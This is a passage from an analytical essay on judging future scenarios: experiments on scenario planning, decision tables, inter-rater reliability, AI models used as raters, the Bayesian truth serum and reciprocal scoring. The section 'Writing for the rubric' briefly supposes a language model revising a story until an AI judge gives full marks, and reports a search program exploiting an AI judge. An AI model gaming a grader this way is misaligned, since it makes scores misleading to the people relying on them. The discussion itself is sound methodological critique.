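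Between the first and last questionnaires, experts at a state transport department changed 189 of 343 judgments (55 percent), and experts at an ocean port changed 198 of 285 (69 percent). But any step up or down the confidence scale counted as a change, and there was no control group to show how many answers would have changed anyway. The net effect was much smaller. At the transport department, recommendations in favour of an investment fell from 274 to 249.

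Average confidence at the port hardly moved, from 0.811 before the workshop to 0.814 after it. Two earlier experiments with students had found clear effects, but in opposite directions. Paul Schoemaker's MBA students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for their forecasts. Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology students became more confident, even about matters such as Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead.

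The direction of the changes is better evidence that the scenarios had an effect. After the port experts worked on a single scenario, 47 percent of their changed judgments moved in favour of the investment. The share was 63 percent for investments the group had voted useful in that scenario and 31 percent for those it had voted wasteful. Random ticking would not produce this pattern. However, someone who has just used poker chips to vote for a rail line in front of colleagues has a reason to favour it on the next questionnaire, even if they have learned nothing about railways.

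Experts also changed only about 36 percent of the judgments they had been surest of after one scenario, compared with more than 70 percent of the rest. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since a person who is already completely certain can't become more so. But it may also mean that scenarios have the least effect on the people whose overconfidence they are meant to reduce.

In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four ways of funding 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, which was the least flexible, to allocating money without naming any projects. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent. Flexibility makes sense for someone who has realised how uncertain the next thirty years are, but money that is only set aside does not provide infrastructure for moving freight.

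Good writing can affect readers too. In *Crafting the "Myths of the Future"*, Coons (2019) wrote high-quality and low-quality scenarios for a consumer goods company in Colorado and tested the reactions of 165 readers, 83 of whom had attended a scenario workshop. The test was a questionnaire designed for films, video games and virtual reality. It measures "sense of presence", which includes how far readers feel drawn in and how natural the imagined world seems.

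Among people who had not attended a workshop, the high-quality version scored 3.67 out of 5 for naturalness and the low-quality version 2.97. Among those who had, the scores were almost identical, at 3.85 and 3.86. Coons suggests that a workshop may make up for poor writing. That is possible, but most of the people who had not attended came from outside the company, so the groups also differed in other ways. If the writing did affect the scores, people who judge a scenario by how real it feels may be responding partly to how well it is written.

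Coons did not measure whether readers changed their beliefs or decisions. The questionnaire covered unpleasant effects such as eyestrain and headaches, and people who had skipped the workshop reported more of these with the high-quality version. Coons finds this exciting because scenarios are supposed to jolt their readers, but these symptoms are poor evidence that readers formed a new mental model.

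### Why a changed mind may be a worse one

Even if a scenario exercise changes how people think, the change may not improve their decisions. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, found that participants in four companies tended to shift towards more intuitive decision-making. Intuition can serve a firefighter well after hundreds of fires, but a minister facing the first economy run largely by AI has no such experience, so the same shift could make the minister's decisions worse.

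*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which the benefit is also unclear. Participants used a decision tool with either scenarios or forecasts to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Those with scenarios more often chose robust strategies, which did well across the whole range of uncertainty. The main reason seems to be that they paid more attention to the worst cases. Focusing on the worst cases is wise if the fish stock might really collapse, but if a collapse is very unlikely, fishing crews may give up income every year to guard against it.

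Philip Tetlock could check whether minds had changed for the better because his study of expert forecasts lasted almost twenty years and many of the events resolved. Econlib (2006) quotes his description of consultants who ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures and build full stories about how each could come about. Tetlock tried this on some of his experts, and Collins describes the results in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the 2005 book.

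One question, asked around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, was whether Canada would break up. When Tetlock asked the simple question, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he divided the possibilities into many smaller scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bad feeling, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. This error is related to the conjunction fallacy, but it can occur without anyone judging a detailed story more likely than a simple one, because slightly overestimating the probability of each scenario is enough to produce it.

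The problem was worst among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Foxes had been better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. After the exercise, the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, but their accuracy still fell to the hedgehogs' level.

The adjustment didn't repair the damage, and a simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving Quebec a 20 percent chance of leaving. An organiser then lists eight ways it could leave and four ways it could stay. The forecaster gives each of the eight 10 percent and each of the four 30 percent, for a total of 80 + 120 = 200 percent. Halving every number brings the total back to 100, but the chance of leaving is now 40 percent. It has doubled without any new information about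 Quebec, partly because the organiser listed more ways to leave than to stay. A workshop that considers six ways for people to lose influence to AI and one way for them to keep it could raise estimates of that loss in the same way.

Scenario exercises don't always harm accuracy. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a later project that trained forecasters in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development for less than an hour a year. Collins calls this training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgment. The scenario training covered best and worst cases, but it also taught forecasters to make their probabilities add up to 100 percent. Imagining many futures may therefore harm accuracy mainly when forecasters don't check that total.

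Gökmen (2022), in *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry*, reviewed the research and similarly found evidence for several of the benefits that scenario planners hope for, but also undesirable effects on some users. To tell the two apart, researchers need a standard of good judgment that doesn't depend on how much people changed. They can test for framing bias, check whether probabilities that should add up to 1 do so, or score forecasts that will resolve within a year or two.

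Researchers could also give half the participants a sound scenario and the other half a version with one broken causal step. In the Leeds example, the broken version might have the company run short of water because it repaired its mains. If both versions changed people's minds equally, the changes would show that people respond to stories, but not whether the sound scenario gave them good reason to change their minds.

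### The argument for more experiments

Planners have at least 23 distinct ways to create scenarios, and researchers have tested few of them. Partly for this reason, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) argue for more experiments in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*. They are responding to an objection that the management scholar Henry Mintzberg made in 1977. He argued that organisations behave as they do because their surroundings are complex, and that a laboratory removes this complexity. On this view, an experiment that isolates one cause can't show much about a process in which dozens of causes interact.

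Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the causes interact but reject the conclusion. A doctor who expects a drug and social support to work best together may still want to test each alone before testing the combination. Researchers could similarly test the effect of writing a story or of discussing it in a group. Case studies would help explain how any changes found in these experiments come about.

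They give an example that combines the two. Audia, Locke and Smith studied company records and came to suspect that past success makes managers keep their strategy even when conditions change. They then gave two groups the same task, but told one group that the organisation had done well and the other that it had done badly. The results supported their suspicion.

The ideal experiment would choose participants at random from the people who make strategy and assign them at random to use scenarios or not. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, no study of scenario planning has done both. Meissner and Wulf used random assignment, but their participants were students working on a simplified problem. Random assignment would be hard inside a company, because half the directors would have to go through the exercise without talking to the other half. Derbyshire and colleagues would settle for running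 a full exercise in one real company and repeating it in several others. They would expect a genuine effect to appear in many of the companies, though perhaps not all.

In a reply to critics, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) concede that the number of participants needed rises quickly once researchers try to account for differences between organisations. They still think imperfect experiments are worth running because evidence accumulates over many studies. This seems right, given how little evidence there is now.

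Their measure of success is more doubtful. They consider scenario planning effective if it changes how people see the outside world, making them recognise how uncertain it is. By that measure, Tetlock's exercise might have counted as a success with the foxes, who took more possibilities seriously, even though they forecast worse as a result.

### Does the scenario change the choice?

A scenario is decision-relevant if taking it seriously could change which option someone chooses. You can test this by listing the options, scoring each one in every scenario, and checking whether adding a scenario changes the ranking. The table shows three policies for Leeds, with invented scores out of 100 for how well residents would fare after paying for each policy.

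| Policy | The city grows | A chemical spill closes the main reservoir | The national power grid fails for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the mains | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| Build a pipeline from Northumberland | 60 | 80 | 5 |
| Do neither | 30 | 10 | 5 |

If the planners consider only growth, repairs rank first. If they add the spill and weight both scenarios equally, the pipeline averages 70 and repairs average 50, so the choice changes to the pipeline.

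Equal weights probably exaggerate the danger of a spill. If the chance of a spill is p, and the city grows otherwise, repairs score 80 − 60p on average and the pipeline scores 60 + 20p. The two are equal when p is 0.25, so the planners only need to agree whether a spill is more or less likely than one in four. If everyone puts it at about 2 percent, they should repair the mains.

Planners who refuse to use probabilities can compare regrets instead. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy in a given scenario. Repairs have a regret of 0 if the city grows and 60 after a spill, while the pipeline has a regret of 20 if the city grows and 0 after a spill. Planners who choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret would pick the pipeline, even if a spill is very unlikely. Whether a scenario is relevant can therefore depend on how its readers make decisions.

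The power failure is the most dramatic of the three scenarios. The pumps stop, crowds fight over bottled water in the dark and nurses carry buckets up the hospital stairs. But none of the policies keeps the pumps running, so all three score 5 and have zero regret in this scenario. Adding the same score to every policy can't change their order, whatever weight the planners give it. People might remember the scenario for years, but it doesn't help anyone choose among these policies.

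Before dropping the scenario, the planners should check whether an option is missing from the table. If backup generators for the pumps would raise the score in a power failure from 5 to 60, the scenario becomes relevant once generators are added. A vivid scenario may be most useful for helping planners think of such options.

Some planners avoid the problem by starting from the decision. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015), Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues study a form of scenario discovery that looks for cases where a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Every scenario found this way challenges the policy, but it changes the choice only if some alternative would do better.

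However, scenarios built for one decision are expensive. *The Scenario Culture* points out that general scenarios are cheaper because many people can reuse them, but less relevant to any particular question. Relevance also depends on who is choosing. A city council can subsidise solar panels but cannot control the wholesale price of electricity, so a scenario about that price may be relevant to different choices for the council than for the national government.

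The test is whether a scenario should change a choice, regardless of whether it does. Citrini's memo may have helped move share prices, but that alone doesn't show that selling was right. A scenario can also pass the test without changing anyone's mind, if its readers had already taken that future into account.

### Which remedies depend on the thesis?

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies for gradual disempowerment that range from measuring the problem to restricting what AI systems may do. A legislator who is unsure about the thesis can compare how useful each remedy would be in three futures. In the first, the thesis is right, and people lose influence because AI has replaced them. In the second, AI replaces just as many workers, but voters keep control of their governments. In the third, AI mostly helps people do their jobs. The remedies below come from Kulveit and colleagues, but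 the entries are rough judgments and open to dispute.

| Remedy | The thesis is right | Jobs go, but voters keep control | AI mostly assists workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how much of the economy and government AI runs | Gives early warning | Helps to plan for lost jobs | Cheap, and can calm false fears |
| Require AI output in areas such as law to be understandable | Lets people see what to object to | Helps courts and voters | Helps courts and voters |
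| Tax AI revenue and give people the money | Supports households, but makes the state depend on AI profits | Supports households | Less need for it |
| Require human oversight of critical decisions | Preserves some influence while the law holds | Catches some errors but slows work | Catches some errors but slows work |
| Restrict AI systems from owning assets or trading | Keeps economic power with people | Mostly a cost | Mostly a cost |

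The first two remedies look worthwhile in every column, so a legislator can support them without having an opinion on gradual disempowerment. Adding the scenario to the table doesn't change the choice about these two, as with the power failure in Leeds. The scenario may still have been useful if nobody had thought of the remedies before.

The AI tax makes sense whenever many people lose their wages, whether or not the thesis is right, but the thesis affects what form the tax should take. If voters will keep control of the government, a monthly payment from the treasury works well. If politicians listen less to people who depend on the state, it would be safer to give citizens shares in AI companies, so that their income doesn't depend on next year's budget.

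Human oversight also has to be split into measures that are justified without the thesis and measures that depend on it. Having a doctor check an AI system's diagnosis is worthwhile if the doctor catches mistakes, a reason unrelated to political influence. Employing officials to approve decisions that AI already makes better than they do, just so that the government still needs people, is worth the money only if the thesis is right. The same is largely true of restricting AI systems from owning assets and of subsidising human work in sectors where machines would be cheaper. These last three are the remedies for which a legislator has to decide how likely the thesis is.

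The value of restrictions also depends on whether they would work. Suppose permanent disempowerment would be a loss of 100, and a restriction would cause a loss of 2 in every future but have a 10 percent chance of preventing disempowerment if the thesis is right. The expected benefit is then 10 times the probability of the thesis, so the restriction is worth having if that probability is above 20 percent. If the restriction has only a 1 percent chance of working, the expected benefit can't exceed 1, and the restriction isn't worth having even if the thesis is certain. An argument about whether a restriction can survive competition between companies and countries may therefore matter more to the choice than another argument about whether the thesis is true.

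A legislature could also pass restrictions today that would take effect only if labour's share of national income fell below a set level. This resembles the flexible options that some of the freight experts came to prefer, and it would do little harm if the thesis is wrong. But if the thesis is right, AI companies would have years to lobby for repeal before the restrictions applied.

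## Do judges agree when they rate scenarios?

The entries in that table of remedies are rough judgments, and another legislator might fill it in differently. Most standards for scenarios also require judgment. A critic can prove that two claims contradict each other, but has to judge whether a causal step is plausible or whether a missing future matters. If two careful readers give the same scenario a 2 and a 5 for plausibility, its rating depends mostly on who read it. Researchers therefore measure inter-rater reliability, which is how closely independent judges agree when they rate the same items.

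### How to measure agreement

Counting how often two judges give the same score can be a misleading way to measure agreement. Suppose Judges A and B both rate two sets of four scenarios for plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set, Judge A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed set, Judge B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Uniform set, Judge A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
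| Uniform set, Judge B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The ratings of the mixed set are more useful than those of the uniform set, even though the judges never give the same score in the mixed set and do so half the time in the uniform set. Both judges find the first two scenarios in the mixed set much more plausible than the last two, so a planner could drop the last two with some confidence. In the uniform set, the differences between the scenarios are no bigger than the differences between the judges.

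The intraclass correlation measures agreement as, roughly, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the scenarios rather than from the judges. Its simplest version is (B − W) ÷ (B + (k − 1)W), where k is the number of judges. W is the variance among the scores given to a single scenario, averaged over all scenarios. B is k times the variance of the scenarios' average scores.

In the mixed set, the average scores are 4.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Their variance is 3, so B is 6. The two scores for each scenario are one point apart, so W is 0.5. The intraclass correlation is (6 − 0.5) ÷ (6 + 0.5), about 0.85. In the uniform set, B is 0.33 and W is 0.25, so the correlation is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a correlation below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent.

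These figures are for a single judge. The average of several judges' ratings is more reliable, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one judge has a reliability of r, the average of k judges has a reliability of kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.30, the average has a reliability of 0.56 for three judges and 0.81 for ten.

### How closely do people agree?

Lay readers may hardly agree. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of 234 short scenarios about harms from AI, such as political manipulation and unemployment. Six or seven lay readers had rated each scenario for severity, plausibility and the number of people it would affect. Inter-rater reliability averaged 0.07 and ranged from 0.03 to 0.19. If 0.07 is the reliability of a single reader, averaging the ratings of seven readers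 raises it only to about 0.35, and reaching 0.75 would take about 40 readers.

Barnett and colleagues attributed the low figure to the subjectivity of the ratings and collected many more of them for 18 scenarios. Each of 109 Americans rated six scenarios, so every scenario received about 36 ratings. Ratings did not differ significantly by gender, race or age. The disagreement therefore seems to be between individuals rather than demographic groups, and a bigger panel would help more than a better balanced one. The scenarios may also be part of the cause. A language model wrote them, and if they all sounded about equally plausible, they would resemble the uniform set.

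Researchers often try to improve agreement with a rubric, a guide to what an item must contain to earn each rating. For *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (2019), Wicke, Dhami and colleagues made a rubric with five criteria from the same literature as the lists of standards described earlier. In December 2015, they asked 40 students at a Turkish university to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering. The students wrote 135 scenarios about the following six months. In the table, "drivers" are the forces that bring about an outcome.

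| Criterion | What a scenario needs for a "high" rating | Scenarios rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Drivers, outcomes, background and some thought about assumptions | 56.0% |
| Context | At least three contexts, such as politics, the economy and security | 60% |
| Plausibility | Explicit links between specific drivers, outcomes and assumptions | 51.9% |
| Coherence | No contradictions | 98.5% |
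| Order effects | The further effects of every outcome | 61.9% |

Definitions like these make ratings easier to repeat but change what the judges are rating. A story in which the ban makes the Turkish lira worthless within a week could get a high plausibility rating if it spelled out every step. This rubric's "plausibility" is close to causal transparency, so a reader who sees only the label will misunderstand the result.

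Nearly every scenario passes the coherence criterion. When judges rate 133 of 135 scenarios as high, they can hardly avoid agreeing, but their ratings don't help anyone choose among the 133. The students wrote for under two hours, so their stories were probably too short to contain many contradictions. The criterion would be much harder to apply to a long scenario such as Citrini's memo, where critics argued for weeks about whether the accounts added up.

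Wicke and colleagues tested and retested their criteria and kept only those that coders could apply consistently. This is a sensible precaution, but coders agree more easily with their own earlier ratings than with each other's.

Coherence again rated highest when Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) set the same refugee task in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*. Participants learned a technique in which analysts write a baseline scenario, a best case and a worst case. Scenarios of all three types were significantly more likely to rate high on coherence than on the other four criteria. Quality did not depend on the type of scenario, but the scenarios people wrote first did better on the criteria of context and order effects than the later ones. The writers may have got tired, or they may have seen no point in repeating background they had just given. A judge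 who marks each scenario separately can't tell which explanation is right, and will mark down a good second scenario for relying on the first.

Önkal and Dhami (2025), in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, used the same five criteria to rate scenarios produced with a quick method common in defence and security work. They also examined whether quality was related to the number of drivers people used and to the warning signs they listed for monitoring. Using one rubric across several studies makes techniques easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether an unrelated team would give the same scenarios the same marks.

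Judges can also reach agreement by talking. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, had two people code 213 scenarios about the pandemic, most of them from the first half of 2020. Neither coder knew what the researchers expected to find. They worked alone, then met for several rounds until they agreed on everything. The scenarios did poorly. In 77 percent of cases, the writers had worked at a distance from the people the scenario was about, and 83.1 percent of the scenarios were simple, often just a paragraph or a few bullet points. But agreement after several rounds of discussion is weak evidence that the criteria are clear, because one coder may have given in to the other. Their level of agreement before they first met is a more useful measure.

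The coders even had to decide how many scenarios there were. They concluded that three apparent scenarios in one publication were a single continuous story and that another publisher's four were really three, which reduced the total from 216 to 213. Crawford and Wright report that only 7.5 percent of the dataset spelled out implications for action, but they divided 16 publications by 213 scenarios. Dividing by the 43 publications instead gives 37 percent. The Economist Intelligence Unit alone wrote 48 of the scenarios, so one publisher's habits have more than a fifth of the weight in every percentage calculated per scenario.

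In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) present a newer rubric for crisis management scenarios. They tested its inter-rater reliability with scholars and practitioners before using it in their own research. Their main addition to the usual criteria is creativity, which makes sense because judges who score only coherence and completeness will favour obvious stories. But creativity is hard to define by listing what a scenario must contain, and judges with different experience are likely to disagree about which scenarios are creative. For example, a flood that cuts off a hospital's oxygen supply may seem inventive to a city councillor but familiar to an emergency planner who practised for it last year.

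Readers who have no rubric must use other cues. In *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!* (2020), Schmidt-Scheele points out that little is known about how users judge plausibility, although planners widely assume that plausibility makes scenarios effective. Schmidt-Scheele's book *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020) tests some explanations in an experiment and describes how the judgments vary with the method used to create the scenarios. So two readers might disagree about the same future because one read it as a story and the other saw it in a table.

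Some of the cues have nothing to do with the content. Braunreiter et al. (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, found that executives in the Swiss energy industry often use only a few of the many scenarios available, and that familiarity with the publisher and its style of reporting plays an important part in which ones they choose. Two executives could therefore agree that a scenario is credible because both trust its publisher, even if neither has examined the argument. Organisers of a rating exercise can prevent this fairly easily by removing the publisher's name and logo.

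### AI models as judges

Finding 40 readers for every scenario is expensive, so researchers have started to use AI models instead. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model write 8,356 short scenarios about AI agents causing problems at work, and a Google model rate all of them. The researchers also recruited 45 workers from ten occupations, who each rated ten scenarios about their own job. Their 450 ratings covered only about 100 different scenarios.

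| Average score out of 5 | Workers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the job task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

La Malfa and colleagues take the high plausibility scores as a sign that the scenarios are well grounded. They think the AI judge rated the scenarios unoriginal because its training text contained similar patterns. That familiarity might also explain the plausibility scores, since a story that resembles thousands of others will seem both likely and stale. If so, an AI judge would tend to mark down unusual scenarios, which are the ones planners need to challenge their assumptions. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by checking whether the scenarios the model rates most original are also the ones it rates least plausible.

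The averages don't show whether the workers and the AI judge agree on individual scenarios. An AI judge could average 4.81 and still give its few low marks to the scenarios that workers found most convincing.

La Malfa and colleagues checked the AI judge by having a second model rate 370 of the scenarios again. The two judges rarely gave exactly the same score, but when the researchers grouped the scores into positive, neutral and negative, the judges agreed on 98.9 percent of the plausibility ratings. One drawback is that the second model belonged to the same OpenAI family as the model that wrote the scenarios, and models tend to rate their own output more highly.

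That figure is less impressive than it looks. For a judge to average 4.81 out of 5, at least nine in ten of its scores must be 4s or 5s. Two judges who each rated 99 percent of scenarios plausible, and picked the exceptions at random, would still match about 98 percent of the time. This is the same problem as with the uniform set. Researchers would have to include some implausible scenarios to find out whether AI judges can tell them from plausible ones.

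Barnett and colleagues adjusted an AI judge's instructions until its ratings resembled those of lay people. They then compared its ratings with the average human ratings for the 18 scenarios that had about 36 human ratings each. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. With only 18 scenarios, chance could easily move these figures by 0.1 or 0.2. The judge was o3-mini, a fairly old model, so current ones may do better. Two Claude models gave consistently lower scores than o3-mini, although the difference wasn't significant for how much a policy would reduce a harm. An AI judge's score therefore means little by itself, and it is safer to compare two scores from the same judge.

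An AI judge could match human ratings perfectly and still be wrong. If most readers wrongly think that people could never lose political influence gradually, a model that predicts their ratings will repeat their mistake.

### Writing for the rubric

Writers who know how judges will rate a scenario can write it to get a high rating. If the story in which Leeds runs out of water gets a low rating for context on the refugee study's rubric, the writer can raise it to high by adding one sentence each about the city council, house prices and crime. A few more sentences on the further effects of each outcome will also raise the rating for order effects to high. These additions make the story score much better without improving its explanation of why the reservoirs are empty. A language model could make these changes in seconds, and could keep revising until an AI judge gave the story full marks.

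Barnett and colleagues' study shows that a program searching for high scores can select infeasible options, although theirs searched for policies rather than scenarios. The program tried combinations of policies against AI harms. For each combination, a language model rewrote the scenarios as if the policies were in force, and the AI judge rated how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. In runs that didn't factor in cost, two thirds of the winning combinations included at least one policy that a member of the research team had marked as legally or technically infeasible. One such policy would have made it illegal to use AI to misrepresent the facts.

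The program was also supposed to discard any combination whose scenario scored below 3 out of 5 for plausibility, but it did so less than 0.1 percent of the time. The AI judge was rating the story, and a story in which an impossible law works well can still read smoothly. The researchers judged feasibility themselves, and they were far from unanimous. Their average chance-corrected agreement on cost was 0.48, which is usually described as moderate.

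The broken Leeds scenario suggested earlier for testing readers could also test rubrics. In it, the company runs short of water because it repaired its mains. Someone could polish the scenario until it had plenty of context, no contradictions and an explicit link at every step. If judges using the rubric then rated it as highly as the sound version, they would be rating presentation. Organisers could also keep a few criteria secret until the writers had finished, though this would work only once or twice before writers learned what to expect.

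### Why agreement is not accuracy

Judges can agree closely and still be wrong, even when nobody is trying to impress them. If a factory sets all its thermometers three degrees too high, five of them on the same wall will show nearly the same temperature, and their average will still be about three degrees too high.

Human judges can also share an error that averaging doesn't remove. Suppose 25 judges estimate the probability of some step in a scenario, and all rely on the same outdated survey, which makes their estimates 20 percentage points too low. Each judge also makes a personal error of about 10 points in one direction or the other. Averaging reduces the personal errors to about 2 points, because they partly cancel out, but the result is still about 20 points too low. The formula for the reliability of an average uses only the differences between judges, so it would rate the panel as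 excellent despite the shared error.

The refugee study could have shown whether highly rated scenarios are more accurate, but Wicke and colleagues did not compare accuracy with the quality ratings. Turkey decided to restrict entry a few weeks after the students had written their scenarios, so the researchers could check the 176 forecasts in the students' first scenarios. About 44 percent came true within six months. The researchers compared accuracy with the number of forecasts, which made no difference, and with features such as the forecasts' subject and level of detail. Comparing it with the ratings would also be worthwhile, because if the less accurate scenarios got the top marks, the rubric would need rewriting however well the judges agreed.

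### The Bayesian truth serum

Judges may also misreport their opinions. The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but only once the outcome is known. Someone rating a scenario about 2060 can safely say whatever pleases an employer. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT published the Bayesian truth serum, a method for rewarding honest answers when nobody will ever learn the truth.

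Each judge answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how many of the others will choose each answer. Judges earn points if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and lose points if their prediction is poor. The score is

ln(x̄ₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ ÷ x̄ⱼ)

where k is the answer the judge gave, x̄ₖ is the share of judges who gave it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. In the second part, yⱼ is the judge's own prediction for answer j, and the sum covers all the possible answers. This part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The number α, which must be positive, sets how much predictions count.

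For example, ask 100 judges about the fourth link of the revenue chain: would politicians give less weight to citizens if the state lived on AI profits? Suppose 40 say yes and 60 say no. Those who say yes each predict that 35 percent of the group will say yes, and those who say no each predict 20 percent. The geometric mean of the predictions is then 25 percent for "yes" and 73.6 percent for "no". With α set to 1, the scores (rounded) are:

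| Judge's answer | Points for the answer | Points for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| No | ln(0.60 ÷ 0.736) = −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.31 |

"Yes" wins although most judges said no, because it was more common than the group had predicted.

This doesn't give everyone a reason to say yes, because the judges don't know the result when they answer. A judge who thinks the answer is yes expects 35 percent of the group to agree. This judge also expects those who disagree to predict a lower figure, bringing the average prediction to about 24 percent, so "yes" should be more common than predicted. A judge who thinks the answer is no expects 80 percent to say no, against an average prediction of about 77 percent, so "no" looks like the better choice. Both judges treat their own opinion as some evidence of what other people think, and so expect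 it to be more common than the group will predict.

The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned or felt. The assumption of shared beliefs is hard to meet for gradual disempowerment, because people who disagree about it often start from very different views of politics and technology. Honesty is also the best strategy only if the others are honest, so judges who agree on their answers in advance can defeat the method.

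A high score also doesn't mean that the answer is correct. Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to choose answers, because people who know an unusual fact often know that others don't. Many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted. This method can correct an error that most judges share, if a minority knows the right answer.

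If all the judges share an error, the method can't detect it. Suppose every judge believes that AI companies could never move their profits abroad and expects the others to believe it too. They all give the same answer and correctly predict that the others will, so each scores zero whether or not the companies can move their profits.

### Reciprocal scoring

The truth serum works with choices between fixed answers, but a legislator may want a probability. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. An organiser divides the forecasters into two teams that don't communicate, and scores each person by how far their forecast is from the other team's median. If you say 20 percent and the other team's median is 30 percent, your score with squared error is (0.2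 − 0.3)², or 0.01. Lower is better, as with the Brier score.

The idea is that two teams with the same evidence and no way to coordinate will most easily agree if each tries to give the true answer. If you expect the other team to think hard about the question, your best guess at their answer is usually your own best estimate.

Karger and colleagues first tried this on questions that would resolve, so that they could compare it with ordinary scoring. Forecasters rewarded for matching other forecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the outcome. The researchers then had two groups estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Nobody can observe such effects directly, because a country can't follow two policies at the same time. The groups produced similar estimates, but a shared mistake about the virus could also have led them to agree. The first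 result is more valuable because it compares the forecasts with what happened.

The method also gives people a reason to leave out what only they know. Suppose a former finance official has good grounds for putting the chance that a country will soon depend on AI revenue at 60 percent, but expects the other team, which lacks this information, to say 30 percent. If that is right, the official receives a penalty of (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.09, for reporting 60 percent and no penalty for reporting 30 percent. This may not matter much on a well-studied question, but it is a serious fault for scenarios, where the most useful person is often the one who has noticed something that others missed.

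Shared error does even more harm here than with the truth serum, because this method rewards it. If both teams rely on the same flawed study and everyone forecasts 10 percent, they all receive a perfect score of 0. If the event then happened, the same forecast would get a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, but that score can't be calculated for a scenario that never resolves.

Organisers can make shared errors less likely by choosing teams with different backgrounds, such as economists and AI engineers. A mistake would then go unnoticed only if both professions made it. But an economist who expects the engineers to overestimate how quickly firms will replace workers now has a reason to copy the overestimate. The organiser could ask the economist for both a personal estimate and a prediction of the engineers' median, but would be able to score only the prediction.

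## Can criticism and red-teaming find the weak steps?

An economist and an engineer may both give a scenario a 10 percent chance without saying which step they doubt. If a critic names the step, the scenario's writers can repair or defend it.

This kind of criticism takes several forms. In open peer critique, authors publish a scenario and anyone may object, as economists did with Citrini's memo. A hydrologist might read the story about Leeds running dry, for example, and write to the newspaper to object. In red-teaming, an organiser assigns people to find the steps at which the story would fail, whether or not they believe the story, as when the water company pays an engineer to attack it. Someone can also write a rival scenario that starts from the same present and ends differently, such as one in which Leeds shrinks and has water to spare.

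In open criticism, critics choose their own targets, so they may all attack one step and ignore the rest. An organiser can tell a red team to cover every step, but its members may argue half-heartedly for objections they don't believe, or go easy on whoever is paying. A rival scenario is good at exposing unstated assumptions, because its writer has to change something to reach a different ending, but it doesn't show which of the two scenarios is wrong.

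### What experiments on organised disagreement found

Management researchers have tested similar methods under other names. A textbook from Macmillan defines devil's advocacy as raising counterarguments to test an idea, even if the speaker doesn't believe them. In dialectical inquiry, group members also propose a different solution. Devil's advocacy is close to red-teaming, and dialectical inquiry is close to writing a rival scenario. Researchers usually compare both with consensus, in which a group talks until everyone agrees.

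In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared two kinds of organised disagreement with consensus. Groups that used either kind made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than consensus groups did. Dialectical inquiry brought out assumptions best. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again. An organisation may therefore soon stop using organised disagreement if its members find it unpleasant.

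Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either method of disagreement did significantly better than their average member. This suggests that the methods get better results because they make better use of what individuals can do. In Leeds, the one planner who knows how old the pipes are might keep quiet in a friendly meeting, but would have a reason to speak if the chair asked for objections.

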